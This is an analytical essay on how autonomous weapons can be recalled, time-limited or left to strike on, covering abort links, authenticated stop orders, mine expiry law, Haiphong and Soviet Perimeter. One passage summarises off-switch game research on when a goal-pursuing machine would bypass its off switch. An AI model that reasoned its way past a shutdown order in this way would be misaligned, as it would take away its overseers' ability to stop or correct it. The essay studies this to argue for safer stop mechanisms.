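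South Korea's plans show how easily a monitoring system can become a weapon system. Its army has begun adding recognition software to the cameras along the demilitarised zone, and has installed machine guns and grenade launchers there that people now operate remotely. In the last phase of the plan, the systems would run by themselves and people would step in only when something went wrong. Bosack would accept autonomy for fixed cameras but wants a person to control anything armed or mobile, partly because defectors sometimes cross the zone on foot.

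## Recalling a weapon by message

An officer can switch off a border gun by hand, but has to send a message to stop a drone that is already over enemy territory. The message has to reach the drone, and the drone has to confirm that the message came from its owner. The software then has to act in time, and the drone has to end its flight without hurting anyone.

### Ending the flight

A weapon that must be able to return has to save fuel for the flight home, which leaves it less time to search. Suppose a drone can fly for nine hours and needs three to reach its search area. It can search for six hours if its owner does not want it back, but only three if it has to be able to return. A returning drone also has to fly past its own side's air defences with a live warhead.

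Other ways of stopping a drone cost less. It can circle while its owner decides what to do, but only until the fuel runs out. It can crash into the sea or an empty field, if it can determine its position. It can disarm its warhead, but it will still come down somewhere, and whoever finds it cannot tell that it is safe. In the last seconds of a dive, it may be too late to do any of this safely, because a drone that swerves away from a tank may hit a nearby house.

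The other side also needs to see that the weapon has stopped, since a drone turning round above a city looks much like one choosing a target. In *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction*, the American physicist Frankel (1990) suggested a procedure for nuclear cruise missiles. A missile that received the order to abort would disarm its warhead, turn towards an ocean or the North Pole, climb so that others could see it more easily, and transmit its new course.

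### Weapons with and without a recall

Some loitering munitions already have an abort function. According to the naval magazine Seapower, the operator of a Switchblade 600, an American tube-launched munition, can "wave off" an attack at any time, for example if non-combatants are too close to the target. The defence publisher Janes lists an encrypted data link and a function for recommitting the munition after a wave-off. The manufacturer, AeroVironment, has also launched one from a Reaper drone and demonstrated control by satellite (*AV Switchblade 600 Loitering Munition System Achieves Pivotal Milestone*, 2025).

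Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, catalogued 24 loitering munitions and found that manufacturers advertise most of them with a two-way link and a way to abort. They also warn that public sources contain little information about how much control operators have in practice. The Israeli Harpy is an exception. According to DefenseMirror's *Precision in the Skies*, it hunts for targets by itself on missions of up to nine hours, including in contested areas. Long endurance does not rule out a recall, since the Harop, from the Harpy's manufacturer, can also fly for nine hours, but an operator can supervise it remotely and call off the attack.

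The US Navy's Block IV Tomahawk cruise missile, which entered service in 2004, also has a two-way satellite link. According to NAVAIR's *Tomahawk*, the Navy can redirect the missile in flight to any of 15 stored targets or to new coordinates. It can also make the missile circle. The link could give an attacker a way in, and Defense Update reports that testers subjected the ship's control system to cyberattacks for this reason. The Navy evidently thinks the flexibility is worth the risk for a missile with a conventional warhead.

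American nuclear bombers used the opposite default. From the late 1950s the Strategic Air Command, which ran them, had a procedure called "fail safe" and later "positive control". On a warning of attack, crews could take off and fly towards their targets, but they turned back at a set point unless they received a coded order to continue. A bomber with a broken radio would therefore turn back, but an enemy could also prevent the attack by blocking the order.

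Underwater vehicles are hard to reach for the same reason the U-boats of 1945 were. Even very low frequency radio reaches only a few tens of metres down, so a vehicle in deeper water has to come up to listen. If it listens every 12 hours, a stop order takes six hours on average to reach it. If each attempt has a 70 per cent chance of success, the average rises to about 11 hours. Listening more often would shorten the delay but make the vehicle easier to find. Recalling the US Navy's Orca, a large uncrewed submarine for laying mines, would not recall the mines it had already laid.

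Nobody can recall a nuclear ballistic missile. According to *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* (Allen and Levin, 2024), governments chose this deliberately because they feared that an enemy could disable the missiles with radio signals.

| Weapon | Can its owner stop it after launch? | What happens if no message arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Switchblade 600 | Yes, while the link works | The operator cannot approve a strike or cancel one already under way |
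| Block IV Tomahawk | Yes, by satellite | It flies on to its stored target |
| Bomber under positive control | Yes, by withholding the order to continue | It turns back |
| Submerged vehicle | Only when it comes up to listen | It carries on, unless its program limits the mission |
| Nuclear ballistic missile | No | It flies on to its target |

### Destroying a missile after launch

American test missiles carry explosives that a safety officer can set off by radio if a missile veers off course. The Strategic Air Command refused to put these explosives on operational missiles. Its commander, General Thomas Power, objected that a recall or self-destruct mechanism would let agents who knew about it "dud" the weapon.

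Frankel wanted to add such a mechanism mainly to deal with accidental and unauthorised launches. The United States and the Soviet Union had each agreed in 1971 to make every effort to destroy or render harmless a missile launched in this way, but the Americans had never built the means to do it. In his scheme, satellites or radar would detect a launch and alert a control centre. Officials with the authority to launch would decide whether anyone had properly ordered it. If nobody had, they would send a destruct code by satellite and tell the target country what was happening.

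Officials would have to act quickly to stop a missile by message. According to Allen and Levin, a missile from the continental United States takes about 30 minutes to reach Russia. Its engines burn for about five minutes, and it then coasts through space for 20 to 25. The descent takes the last minute or so, and hot gas around the warhead blocks radio for most of it. Frankel preferred to destroy the warhead while it coasted, because officials might still be establishing the facts when the engines stopped.

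The target country would also need proof that the warhead had been destroyed, or it might retaliate before the missile was due to arrive. Frankel worried that an attacker could fake a conventional explosion and leave the warhead intact. One of his solutions was to set off the warhead in space with a very small nuclear yield, so that satellites could detect the X-rays.

Frankel answered Power's objection by proposing that the destruct code be a random string of 32 bits, which has about 4.3 billion possible values. If the missile accepted 100 attempts, an enemy's chance of guessing the code would be about 1 in 43 million. Stealing the code would be easier, so he also proposed storing the codes at several sites and splitting some of them into pieces. He accepted that no precaution could eliminate the risk of espionage, so he added a "disable code", for use in a deliberate nuclear war, that would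 permanently switch off the destruct mechanism.

The disable code answers Power's objection well, but it does not allow recall in a war that a government starts on purpose. If the enemy offered to surrender ten minutes after the launch, nobody could stop the missiles. Allen and Levin want a president to be able to abort in case of "accident or reconciliation". That would require leaving the mechanism on during a real attack, which is when Power feared that an enemy would use it. Allen and Levin reply that engineers can now secure a radio channel far better than in Power's day. They are right about the channel, but spies and disloyal officials could still steal the code.

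Another objection, from retired submarine commanders, was that extra parts could make their missiles less reliable. A more serious objection is that a president who believed he could cancel a launch might be more willing to order one. Frankel called this idea of playing "chicken" with nuclear weapons unrealistic, given the previous 40 years, but those years are weak evidence because no president could have cancelled a missile launch then. Frankel also argued that 20 extra minutes for reflection would make a threat to launch on warning of an attack more believable. That would be true only if leaders were more willing to launch, which is the risk the objection raises.

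Cole (2001) reported that Sam Nunn, a former US senator, had proposed fitting self-destruct devices to the missiles of the United States, Russia and other countries, as a cheaper protection against accidental launches than missile defence. Allen and Levin were still calling for such devices in 2024.

### Jamming and recall

The jamming that makes armies want autonomous weapons can also block a recall order. Suppose jamming cuts the link on 40 per cent of flights. A weapon that attacks unless it receives a stop order will miss 40 per cent of those orders. If it instead attacks only with fresh permission, one of the fixes Sparrow examined, jamming will prevent 40 per cent of its attacks. The army has to accept one of these failures, and in the middle of a battle most commanders would rather miss the stop orders.

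The conflict is less severe than this suggests, because a stop order contains far less data than the video an operator needs for steering. If a transmitter sends 20 bits a second instead of 2 million, at the same power and over the same band of frequencies, each bit carries 100,000 times as much energy. A jammer then needs roughly 100,000 times as much power to drown it out. Jamming that prevents an operator from steering a drone may therefore still let a stop order through.

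Slow signals can still be jammed. Frankel calculated that a satellite would need only 12 watts to reach a missile with his destruct code, but he allowed only for the receiver's own electrical noise. By the same arithmetic, the signal from a one-watt jammer 1,000 kilometres away, with a clear line of sight to the missile, would be about as strong at the receiver as the satellite's. Spreading the satellite's signal over a wide band of frequencies would make it much harder to jam.

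Soldiers under attack would like to forge a stop order, but they have no reason to block a genuine one. They may still block it by accident, since a jammer drowns out other signals on its frequencies. Two governments agreeing on a ceasefire could also agree to keep one frequency clear, or to switch off their jammers for the first hour. The people most likely to block the order on purpose are those who want the war to continue, like the Japanese officers who searched the palace for the emperor's surrender recording in 1945.

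A weapon with no receiver, like the drones in the Zaporizhzhia attack, cannot be recalled by message. A receiver that never transmits need not reveal a drone's position, and it could be cheap. But someone could use it to send forged orders, so its value depends on how well the weapon can check them. Even a good receiver will miss some orders behind hills or under water, so the weapon also needs a built-in time limit.

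### Proving who sent the order

The simplest proof that a recall message is genuine is a password that the owner and the weapon both hold, as in Frankel's scheme. This suits a few well-guarded missiles better than thousands of drones, because the enemy will capture some of the drones. If the unencrypted computer in the Zaporizhzhia drone had held a stop password shared by the whole fleet, Ukraine could have used the password to stop every drone with a receiver.

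Giving each drone its own password limits the damage, but the owner then has to send thousands of messages to stop a fleet. American designers faced a similar problem with the codes that unlock nuclear warheads. One option was to share each code among a small batch of weapons, according to *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook on security engineering.

A weapon also needs a way to check that nobody has altered the order on the way. Anderson gives a toy example in which a commander sends a three-digit number. Even numbers mean "attack Russia", odd numbers mean "attack China", and a valid number leaves a remainder of 12 when divided by 337. An enemy who knows how the scheme works but not the secret remainder has a 1 in 337 chance of forging a valid order. But an enemy who overhears the number 12 can add 337 and send 349, which leaves the same remainder but is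 odd, so the missiles go to China instead of Russia. A weak scheme could similarly let an enemy change a stop order for one sector into a stop order for another. Modern systems prevent this by computing a check value from a secret key and every part of the message.

With digital signatures, the weapon does not need to hold a secret. The owner signs orders with a private key that stays at headquarters, and each drone carries only a public key, which can check signatures but cannot create them, so capturing a drone does not help the enemy forge an order. A single broadcast can stop the whole fleet.

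Signatures take time to send over a slow link. A common type is 64 bytes long and takes about ten seconds to send at 50 bits a second, a rate Allen and Levin consider more than enough for a missile. In December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but not in the newer US "post-quantum" standards. They did not mention military links. Post-quantum signatures tend to be longer. The shortest version of ML-DSA, one standard type, is 2,420 bytes and would take almost six and a half minutes at the same rate. An army that switches to it may need a faster link or a shorter kind of proof.

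An enemy could record a genuine stop order during one truce and send it again in the next battle, and its signature would still be valid. Each order therefore needs a serial number or date, and the weapon has to reject any order it has already received. A replayed order to resume attacks would be worse, because it could restart the fighting during a ceasefire. A designer can prevent this by making every stop final until someone resets the weapon by hand. Frankel made a similar choice with his disable code, which nobody could reverse by radio.

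### Keys that outlast a government

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, many of its nuclear missiles were in newly independent Ukraine, but Moscow kept the launch codes and, with them, control of the missiles. After a defeat or a coup, the keys for stopping autonomous weapons could end up with people who no longer have authority, or with nobody. Japan's government could trace the one officer Onoda would obey, but it could not have recovered a secret key if every copy had been destroyed.

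A government can reduce this risk by dividing the key among several officials. Anderson describes a method that the cryptographers Blakley and Shamir invented independently in 1979. The secret is a point on an axis. The government draws a random line through that point and gives each official a different point on the line. One official can't learn anything about the secret from a single point, but any two can use their points to find the line, and the secret is where it crosses the axis. If the government uses a plane instead of a line, it takes three points to find the secret.

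Suppose seven officials hold shares of the key, and each has an even chance of being alive and reachable when the war ends. The chance that enough of them are available to issue the stop order is 77 per cent if any three can issue it together and 94 per cent if any two can, compared with 50 per cent for a single keyholder. But a lower threshold makes it easier for disloyal officials to stop the army's weapons during the war. The calculation also assumes that the officials' fates are independent, which will not be true if they all work in the same building.

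The opposite danger is that ousted officials keep keys that still work. A new government would want to replace the public key in every weapon, but the weapons would accept the replacement only if somebody signed it with an already trusted key. Designers would therefore have to include a recovery key from the beginning, held by a different institution.

### Keys for a ceasefire

Two armies that distrust each other might want some control over each other's weapons. Anderson describes a precedent in the sensors developed to monitor a nuclear test ban. Neither side trusted the other's officials with the keys for signing a sensor's readings, so the sensor had to generate the keys inside its own package after both sides had sealed it.

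Weapons could use a similar arrangement, but if stopping an attack required both sides' keys, either side could keep the fighting going by refusing to use its key. If either side could stop all the weapons alone, neither would accept the arrangement during the war. Instead, a monitor such as the United Nations could hold a key that can stop weapons but never start them. When the ceasefire began, each army would send its weapons a signed order to start accepting that key. A stricter arrangement would require both sides' keys to restart the weapons, but an army would worry about being defenceless if its enemy cheated. No ceasefire agreement appears to have used keys in any of these ways.

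The monitor would also have to know that the weapons obeyed its key. In the method Anderson describes, one side builds several devices and the other takes some apart. If five out of 20 control units were rigged and inspectors dismantled 10 at random, they would miss all five only about 1.6 per cent of the time. They would miss a single rigged unit half the time, so the method is much better at detecting widespread cheating than a few rigged units.

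A weapon's reply could also reveal its location. In the 1970s the United States considered hiding 100 missiles among 1,000 silos, each with a Russian sensor that was supposed to report only whether the silo held a missile. Some kinds of digital signature include a random number, and a sensor could try different numbers until the signature contained a hidden message. Ten hidden bits would have been enough to identify a silo. A drone that sent monitors a signed confirmation that it had stopped could reveal its hiding place in the same way, so its owner would want a type of signature that doesn't let the signer choose a number.

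### Machines that weigh the order

Most present autonomous weapons follow fixed rules, but a more capable machine that pursued a goal might have a reason to ignore a stop order. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analysed a robot that tries to do what a human wants but is unsure what that is. Suppose it estimates that an action has a 60 per cent chance of doing the human 10 units of good and a 40 per cent chance of doing 10 units of harm. Acting at once does 2 units of good on average. Waiting for a human who always decides correctly whether to switch it off does 6, because the human will stop the harmful actions. If the human chose wrongly more than 40 per cent of the time, the robot would do better to bypass the switch. The result therefore depends on the robot being unsure what the human wants and treating the human's choice as good evidence of it. *A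 Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg and colleagues, 2017) also found that a robot has less reason to accept the switch if it is certain of its goal and doubts the human's judgement. An order that the enemy may have forged is weaker evidence still. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) showed that even with a perfectly rational human, the best policy sometimes has the machine act without asking, if each has information the other lacks. This could apply to a drone that detects a target its operator cannot see. It would be safer to put the stop function outside the part of the software that pursues the goal, so that the weapon obeys a valid order without calculating whether it should.

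## Time limits and weapons that expire

Unlike a recall, a built-in time limit doesn't depend on a message reaching the weapon. It still works if the enemy is jamming every frequency or the government that launched the weapon has collapsed. But somebody has to choose the limit in advance, without knowing when an enemy soldier will surrender or when the war will end.

### Tight and long leashes

The difference between a tight leash and a long one, in Sparrow's sense, is largely exposure time, but it also matters whether anyone has looked at the target. The person who fires a torpedo can check the target ship for signs of surrender before launch, but nobody can do this for an uncrewed submarine that hunts all military shipping across a wide area.

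A short time limit does not by itself give people close control over a weapon. A munition that circles over a road for twenty minutes has half the exposure time of a torpedo on a forty-minute run, but nobody has looked at the vehicle it will hit. The time limit only makes it less likely that the crew has surrendered by the time the munition strikes.

Even a very short time limit may not be a sufficient precaution. Sparrow points out that an attacker may owe precautions to the particular person in the weapon's path, so a low average risk might not be enough. Article 41 favours this stricter view because it protects "a person" and sets no acceptable error rate, although the law on precautions requires only what is feasible.

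### When the attack begins

The ICRC holds that an attack begins when the weapon is activated. On that view, a longer exposure time gives the user more possible strikes to foresee. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) describe other possible starting points in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. The attack might begin when someone programs the target profile, when the weapon starts searching, or when it selects a particular person or vehicle.

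The law on mines supports the ICRC's position. *Protocol II as amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), a treaty on mines and booby-traps, bans their indiscriminate use and defines this as "any placement" that breaks certain rules. A soldier therefore has to judge a mine's effects when laying it, and cannot wait until somebody steps on it. By contrast, the United States argued in a 2019 paper, quoted by Boulanin and colleagues, that merely activating a weapon system might not be an attack.

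The ICRC's reading seems better for a weapon that nobody can contact. If a drone takes three hours to reach its search area but has a working link, the choice of reading matters less, because its commander can reconsider on the way. Without a link, he cannot change the decision after launch, and the information behind it is three hours older when the search begins.

It is also unclear when an attack ends. Boulanin and colleagues suggest that it could end when someone deactivates the weapon, when it runs out of ammunition or when it stops searching. If an army suspends its weapons for a ceasefire and switches them on again when the truce fails, a lawyer could treat that as the old attack resuming or as a new one, which would require a fresh legal assessment. Treating it as a new attack is safer, because after a month's truce the people in the area may be farmers rather than fighters.

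The ICRC holds that a self-deactivation mechanism, such as a timer, is not in itself a sufficient precaution under the law. The attacker may have to choose another weapon if a feasible alternative would let a person intervene.

### How the risk grows with time

A simple model shows why a few hours can matter a great deal in some places and hardly at all in others. Enemy soldiers in an area surrender at a rate *a* per hour, and their captors collect those who have surrendered at a rate *b* per hour. The number still fighting shrinks by a fraction *a* each hour. The number who have surrendered and are waiting grows as fighters give up and falls as captors take them away. If *r* is the number waiting divided by the number still fighting, it changes at the rate *a* − (*b* − *a*)*r*. Starting from zero, after *t* hours it is:

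r = a/(b − a) × (1 − e^(−(b − a)t))

In this example with invented rates, 1 per cent of fighters surrender each hour (*a* = 0.01) and a prisoner waits two hours on average for collection (*b* = 0.5). The table gives the share of the people still present who have surrendered, which is *r*/(1 + *r*).

| Time since activation | Captors collect prisoners | Nobody collects them |
|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 0.1% | 0.1% |
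| 40 minutes | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| 9 hours | 2.0% | 8.6% |
| 100 hours | 2.0% | 63% |

If the weapon cannot recognise surrender and strikes people at random, these are also the chances that a strike at that moment hits someone who has surrendered. Collection makes almost no difference over the torpedo's forty minutes, but a very large one over several days. With collection, the share levels off at *a*/*b*, or 2 per cent, because captors remove people as fast as new ones surrender. Sparrow makes the same point when he says that the risk does not grow in proportion to time.

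This is not very reassuring about autonomous weapons, because armies want them partly for places their own soldiers cannot reach. Ten kilometres behind the enemy's lines, *b* may be close to zero, in which case the last column applies. Some people who surrender there would escape on their own or go back to fighting, so 63 per cent is probably too high for a real case.

The model also assumes that people surrender at a steady rate, but real surrenders often come in a rush. If a surrounded force starts to collapse and the surrender rate jumps to 1 per hour while the collection rate stays at 0.5, then after two hours 77 per cent of the people still there will have surrendered. A nine-hour limit set in the morning, when hardly anyone was surrendering, would be too long by the afternoon.

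Software that catches 95 per cent of surrenders and misreads 5 per cent of fighters, as in the earlier example, would reduce the error at the 2 per cent level to about one strike in 930 hitting someone who had surrendered. After 100 hours without collection, the error would still be about one strike in 12. Good recognition and a short exposure time therefore each partly make up for weakness in the other, at least while the war is going on.

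### When the whole war stops

After a general ceasefire takes effect, every offensive strike is wrong, however well the weapon recognises surrender. The risk of making such a strike can look small at each launch. If there is a 1 in 500 chance of a ceasefire starting on any given day, the chance of one starting during a drone's nine-hour flight is about 1 in 1,300. The chance is 21 per cent over the life of a mine that lasts 120 days, and nearly 100 per cent for one that lasts ten years. But the 1 in 1,300 figure is for a single drone flight. An army that keeps 1,000 such drones in the air around the clock will have 1,000 in the air when the ceasefire starts, with an average of four and a half hours of flight left.

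Governments could deal with this by matching the weapons' time limits to the notice they give before a ceasefire. If both armies stop launching weapons once the ceasefire is signed, and every weapon's time limit is shorter than the notice period, all the weapons will expire before the ceasefire begins, without anyone having to send them a signal. Thailand and Cambodia allowed an hour and three quarters between signing and ceasefire in December 2025, and the armistice of 1918 took effect nearly six hours after it was signed. A loitering munition with nine hours of fuel could still have been flying when either ceasefire began.

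Longer notice of a ceasefire would cover more weapons, but people can be killed during the notice period, as they were on the morning of 11 November 1918. It makes more sense to shorten the weapons' time limits once talks become serious. Negotiators would then have to tell the people setting the timers, which governments may be reluctant to allow while the talks are secret.

Battery life is a poor substitute for a deliberate time limit. Most small drones fly for less than an hour. But some in Ukraine land beside a road and wait for a vehicle, which makes them much more like mines. Waiting uses very little power, so they can stay active many times longer than they can fly.

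### The rules of 1907

States first agreed on expiry rules for sea mines. The eighth Hague Convention of 1907 covered contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them. An unanchored mine had to become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it lost control of it. An anchored mine had to become harmless as soon as it broke loose, and a torpedo as soon as it missed. For mines that stayed anchored, governments promised only to do their utmost to make them harmless "within a limited time".

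The one-hour limit starts when a ship's crew loses control of the mine, not when they lay it. They could watch over a drifting mine all day, and the hour would start when they left. This rule is an early version of the idea that a weapon may stay active while somebody is responsible for it and should stop soon afterwards.

When the war ended, each country was to remove the mines it had laid and tell its former enemy where it had anchored mines off the enemy's coast. But the convention had large gaps. A country that did not yet own mines of the required kind only had to convert its stock as soon as possible, and the rules applied only if every country in the war had joined. According to the article *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, the convention has never strictly applied in any war. It also does not cover modern influence mines, which react to a passing ship without contact. The article concludes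 that the convention has still influenced the customary law on sea mines.

### Haiphong, 1972–73

The American mining of Haiphong, North Vietnam's main port, is the best example of mines with timers at the end of a war. On 9 May 1972 US Navy aircraft dropped 36 mines into the shipping channel. Timers kept the mines inactive for three days so that foreign ships could leave, though most stayed. Over the following months the Americans dropped thousands more in North Vietnam's harbours and rivers. In early August a solar storm disturbed the Earth's magnetic field and apparently set off many magnetic mines along the coast before they were due to expire.

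The Paris agreement of January 1973 required the United States to remove, permanently deactivate or destroy the mines. American helicopters and ships swept for them from February to July. Most of the mines had already destroyed themselves or gone dead, and the sweepers set off only one.

The timers had removed most of the danger, but it still took months to show that the water was safe. No shipowner would send a freighter over a minefield just because the country that laid it said the mines had expired. The Navy eventually sailed a specially prepared old landing ship through the Haiphong channel to prove it was clear.

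The United States also used the clearance as a bargaining tool. It stopped sweeping for about two months in the spring, accusing North Vietnam of breaking the agreement. Once all the mines have expired and everyone knows it, the winner of a war loses this leverage. That is good for the people living in the mined area, but it may be one reason why governments do not insist on expiry.

### The limits of 1996

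The amended mines protocol distinguishes three ways a mine can stop working by itself. A self-destruction mechanism blows it up. A self-neutralisation mechanism makes it inoperable without destroying it. A self-deactivating mine stops working when an essential part, such as the battery, runs out for good.

The protocol's technical annex sets reliability standards for anti-personnel mines that artillery or aircraft scatter from a distance. At least 90 per cent of the activated mines must destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up feature that deactivates it, so that no more than 1 in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days.

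The back-up therefore has to disable 99 of every 100 mines that the first mechanism misses. This is easier if the mine needs electricity to go off, because a dead battery that stops the mine from destroying itself also stops it from firing when somebody steps on it. A mine with a purely mechanical fuse has no battery to run down, which is why old pressure mines last for decades.

The ten live mines may also lie among up to 990 dead ones that look exactly the same and still contain explosive, so a clearance team has to treat all 1,000 as live.

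The protocol lets soldiers lay anti-personnel mines by hand without these mechanisms if they mark, fence and monitor the area and clear it before leaving. An army that loses the area to an enemy attack is excused from these duties while the enemy holds it, so the mines may remain active after the safeguards that made them lawful have ended. Scattered anti-vehicle mines need an expiry mechanism only "to the extent feasible". The protocol has 107 parties, according to the United Nations' *Protocol II, as amended on 3 May 1996*.

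When active hostilities end, the parties must clear, remove, destroy or maintain their minefields "without delay". The duty falls on the government that controls the land, according to *CCW Amended Protocol II*, a summary by the UN disarmament office (UNODA). Under the 1907 rule, each country removed its own mines. The newer rule is more practical on land, but it can leave a country to clear thousands of mines that its enemy laid. The protocol does require the side that laid the mines to hand over its records, with some exceptions while its enemy still occupies its territory.

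### Failures in the field

Expiry mechanisms have worked less well in war than promised. In the 1991 Gulf War, American forces used about 118,000 scatterable mines that were supposed to destroy themselves. The Pentagon put their failure rate at about 1 in 10,000, which would have left roughly 12. The US General Accounting Office reported in 2002 that a contractor clearing one part of Kuwait had found well over a thousand.

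About a thousand out of 118,000 is roughly 1 per cent, well below the 10 per cent that the protocol later allowed. But the contractor covered only part of the battlefield, so the true rate was probably higher, and even 1 per cent is a hundred times the Pentagon's figure. The leftover mines were not necessarily live, since their batteries would have run down. Still, a commander should be wary of a failure rate that comes only from a test range, where mines do not land in soft sand or lie in the desert heat for weeks.

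Mines that never expire do far more harm. Mines and unexploded ordnance killed or injured 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). Landmine Monitor (2025), the annual count by the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, recorded 6,279 casualties for 2024. At least 1,955 people died in 2025, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026), and about 84 per cent of that year's casualties were civilians, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). The campaign had recorded 165,724 casualties since 1999 by the time of last year's report, which Common Dreams quotes.

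Syria is the clearest example of weapons outlasting a war. The Assad government fell at the end of 2024 and civilians began to return home. Casualties rose by more than half in 2025, to 1,602, and one of the report's authors called it "a post-war crisis". The government that had laid many of the mines no longer existed, so nobody could have switched them off remotely even if they had carried receivers, but timers would still have worked.

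Time limits would not have prevented all of the 6,929 casualties. The total includes casualties from unexploded shells and bombs, which were supposed to go off at once. Myanmar had the most casualties, 1,891. Both sides in its civil war are still using mines, and a 30-day limit would not help people who step on one in its first week. The harm mines do before they expire is a large part of why most states went further in 1997 and banned anti-personnel mines altogether. The ICRC cites this history in support of its proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

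Clearing leftover mines is slow. MAG, a British mine-clearance charity, reports in *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026) that teams cleared 163 square kilometres and destroyed 115,000 anti-personnel mines in 2025. Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have left the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, citing the security situation in their region, and Ukraine has said it is suspending its participation.

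### Permission that has to be renewed

A timer with a fixed limit cannot respond to events. Alternatively, the owner can give the weapon permission to attack for a short period, such as an hour, and extend the period by radio. The weapon stops if no renewal arrives, so the owner can end its attacks by not sending one.

Renewable permission differs from the arrangement Sparrow criticised, in which a weapon needs permission before every attack. Within the hour the weapon still selects and attacks targets by itself, so it remains autonomous and can keep fighting through a short loss of contact. Renewable permission limits how long the weapon can go on attacking after a ceasefire, but it does not protect a soldier who surrenders five minutes after a renewal, because nobody checks the individual target.

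The table compares three drones that can each fly for nine hours.

| Arrangement | Ceasefire with a working link | Ceasefire under jamming | Jamming in mid-battle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine-hour timer, no receiver | Attacks for up to nine hours | Attacks for up to nine hours | Fights on |
| Nine-hour timer and a receiver for stop orders | Stops at once | Attacks for up to nine hours | Fights on |
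| One-hour permission, renewable | Stops within an hour | Stops within an hour | Stops within an hour |

Commanders worry about the bottom right-hand corner. Renewals can be reliable in ordinary conditions. Suppose the owner sends one every ten minutes and each has a 60 per cent chance of getting through. With one-hour permission, the weapon stops early only after six misses in a row, which would happen on about 12 per cent of nine-hour flights. With two-hour permission, it would take twelve misses in a row, which would happen on fewer than 1 flight in 2,000. However, the longer permission means the weapon may keep attacking for two hours after a ceasefire instead of one.

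Those figures hold only if each miss is independent, and an enemy with a powerful jammer could cause many misses together. By blocking every renewal for an hour, the enemy could stop the whole fleet without shooting down any drones. Many armies would reject a system that jamming could disable in this way. A renewal can be as short as a stop order, which makes it much harder to jam than video, but the owner still has to get one through every hour while the weapon is active.

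The harm done when a weapon stops early also depends on its job. A drone hunting tanks can fly home or crash in a field, and its owner loses at most one drone and a target. If a weapon that protects troops from incoming missiles stops at the wrong moment, many people could die. But its operators are usually beside it and can renew its permission by cable or by pressing a button, neither of which the enemy can jam.

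Time limits are hardest to apply to barriers. To keep 10,000 working mines along a border for two years, an army using mines that last 30 days would have to lay the field about 24 times. That would take about 240,000 mines and repeatedly put its own people in danger. An enemy who learned the expiry date could also wait and attack on day 31. The army could stagger the dates, but it would still have to keep replacing the mines. The five countries that left the 1997 treaty border Russia or lie close to it, so they may well consider long-lasting barriers worth having.

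Renewable permission suits a barrier minefield better than a fixed timer, because the army stays nearby and could renew the permission by buried cable. If the army retreated or its government fell, the renewals would stop and the mines would switch off. Soldiers would object that an enemy could disable part of the minefield by cutting the cable. The army could guard against this by making each permission last a few days, long enough to find and repair a break, and by laying a second cable along another route.

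## Systems built to fight on after command is lost

A weapon that needs its government to keep renewing its permission stops when the renewals stop, but a dead-hand system is designed to strike after the leaders who would have ordered the strike are dead. The known examples all involve nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union came closest to automating such a strike, with a system called Perimeter.

### Why a government would want one

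Soviet leaders in the late 1970s began to fear "decapitation", a nuclear strike that would kill them before they could respond. David Hoffman, an American journalist who wrote *The Dead Hand*, a history of the arms race, explained why in an interview with Daily Kos (2009). The United States was preparing to put Pershing II missiles in West Germany, and the Kremlin thought they could reach Moscow in six to ten minutes. In 1980 President Carter signed a secret directive that made the Soviet leadership a target, and Hoffman says American officials leaked that part on purpose.

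If a country cannot retaliate without its leaders, its enemy has a reason to kill them first. Suppose a government in a crisis would lose 100 if nuclear missiles hit its territory, and nothing otherwise. It believes a surprise strike on the enemy's leaders has a 90 per cent chance of preventing retaliation. Its expected loss is 10 if it strikes, and 100 multiplied by the chance of an enemy attack if it waits. Striking is therefore better if it thinks the chance of an attack is above 10 per cent, which a frightened government easily might. If a dead-hand system cuts the strike's chance of success to 5 per cent, the government does better to wait unless it is more than 95 per cent sure that an attack is coming.

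This works only if the enemy knows about the system, and the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret until after its collapse. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet communications specialist who worked on it in 1984, thought the secrecy was a mistake, and Hoffman agrees. Hoffman guesses, though he says he has no proof, that Soviet officials feared the Americans would target the system if they learned of it.

Perimeter had another use that did not depend on publicity. A leader who received a warning could switch it on and leave the decision to others, instead of having to choose within minutes between launching on a possible false alarm and losing the ability to respond. In that respect, a dead hand can make it less likely that a nuclear war starts by mistake.

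### How Perimeter worked

In peacetime, Soviet missiles physically could not carry out a launch order, according to *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025). Leaders first had to send a "preliminary command", which opened the channels for transmitting a launch order. After a warning of attack, the duty officer at the General Staff, the top military command, would set up a conference call. The call probably had to include the General Secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agreed, they sent the preliminary command from portable terminals, the Soviet "nuclear suitcases". Podvig thinks the threshold for this step was not very high, because they were not yet ordering a launch.

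The preliminary command also authorised a reserve command post to order a launch under certain conditions. Bruce Blair, an American specialist on nuclear command, had described this step much earlier, after interviewing Russians who designed and operated the system. In *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, Blair (1993) writes that the General Staff sends a "fail deadly" message to a radio station in the Moscow military district. The message contains part of the codes that unlock the missiles.

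Hoffman says three or four duty officers sat in a concrete globe buried deep underground outside Moscow. They had a checklist of three conditions:

1. The leadership had switched the system on.
2. The bunker had lost all contact with the Kremlin and the military commanders.
3. Seismic and other sensors showed that nuclear weapons had exploded.

If all three conditions held, the officers could order retaliation. In Blair's version, the equipment would then put together a launch order and send it through a buried low-frequency antenna to sites up to 600 miles away, where it would launch command rockets. For about 30 minutes, these rockets would fly over the missile fields and radio the order directly to the missiles, which would fire without any action by their local crews.

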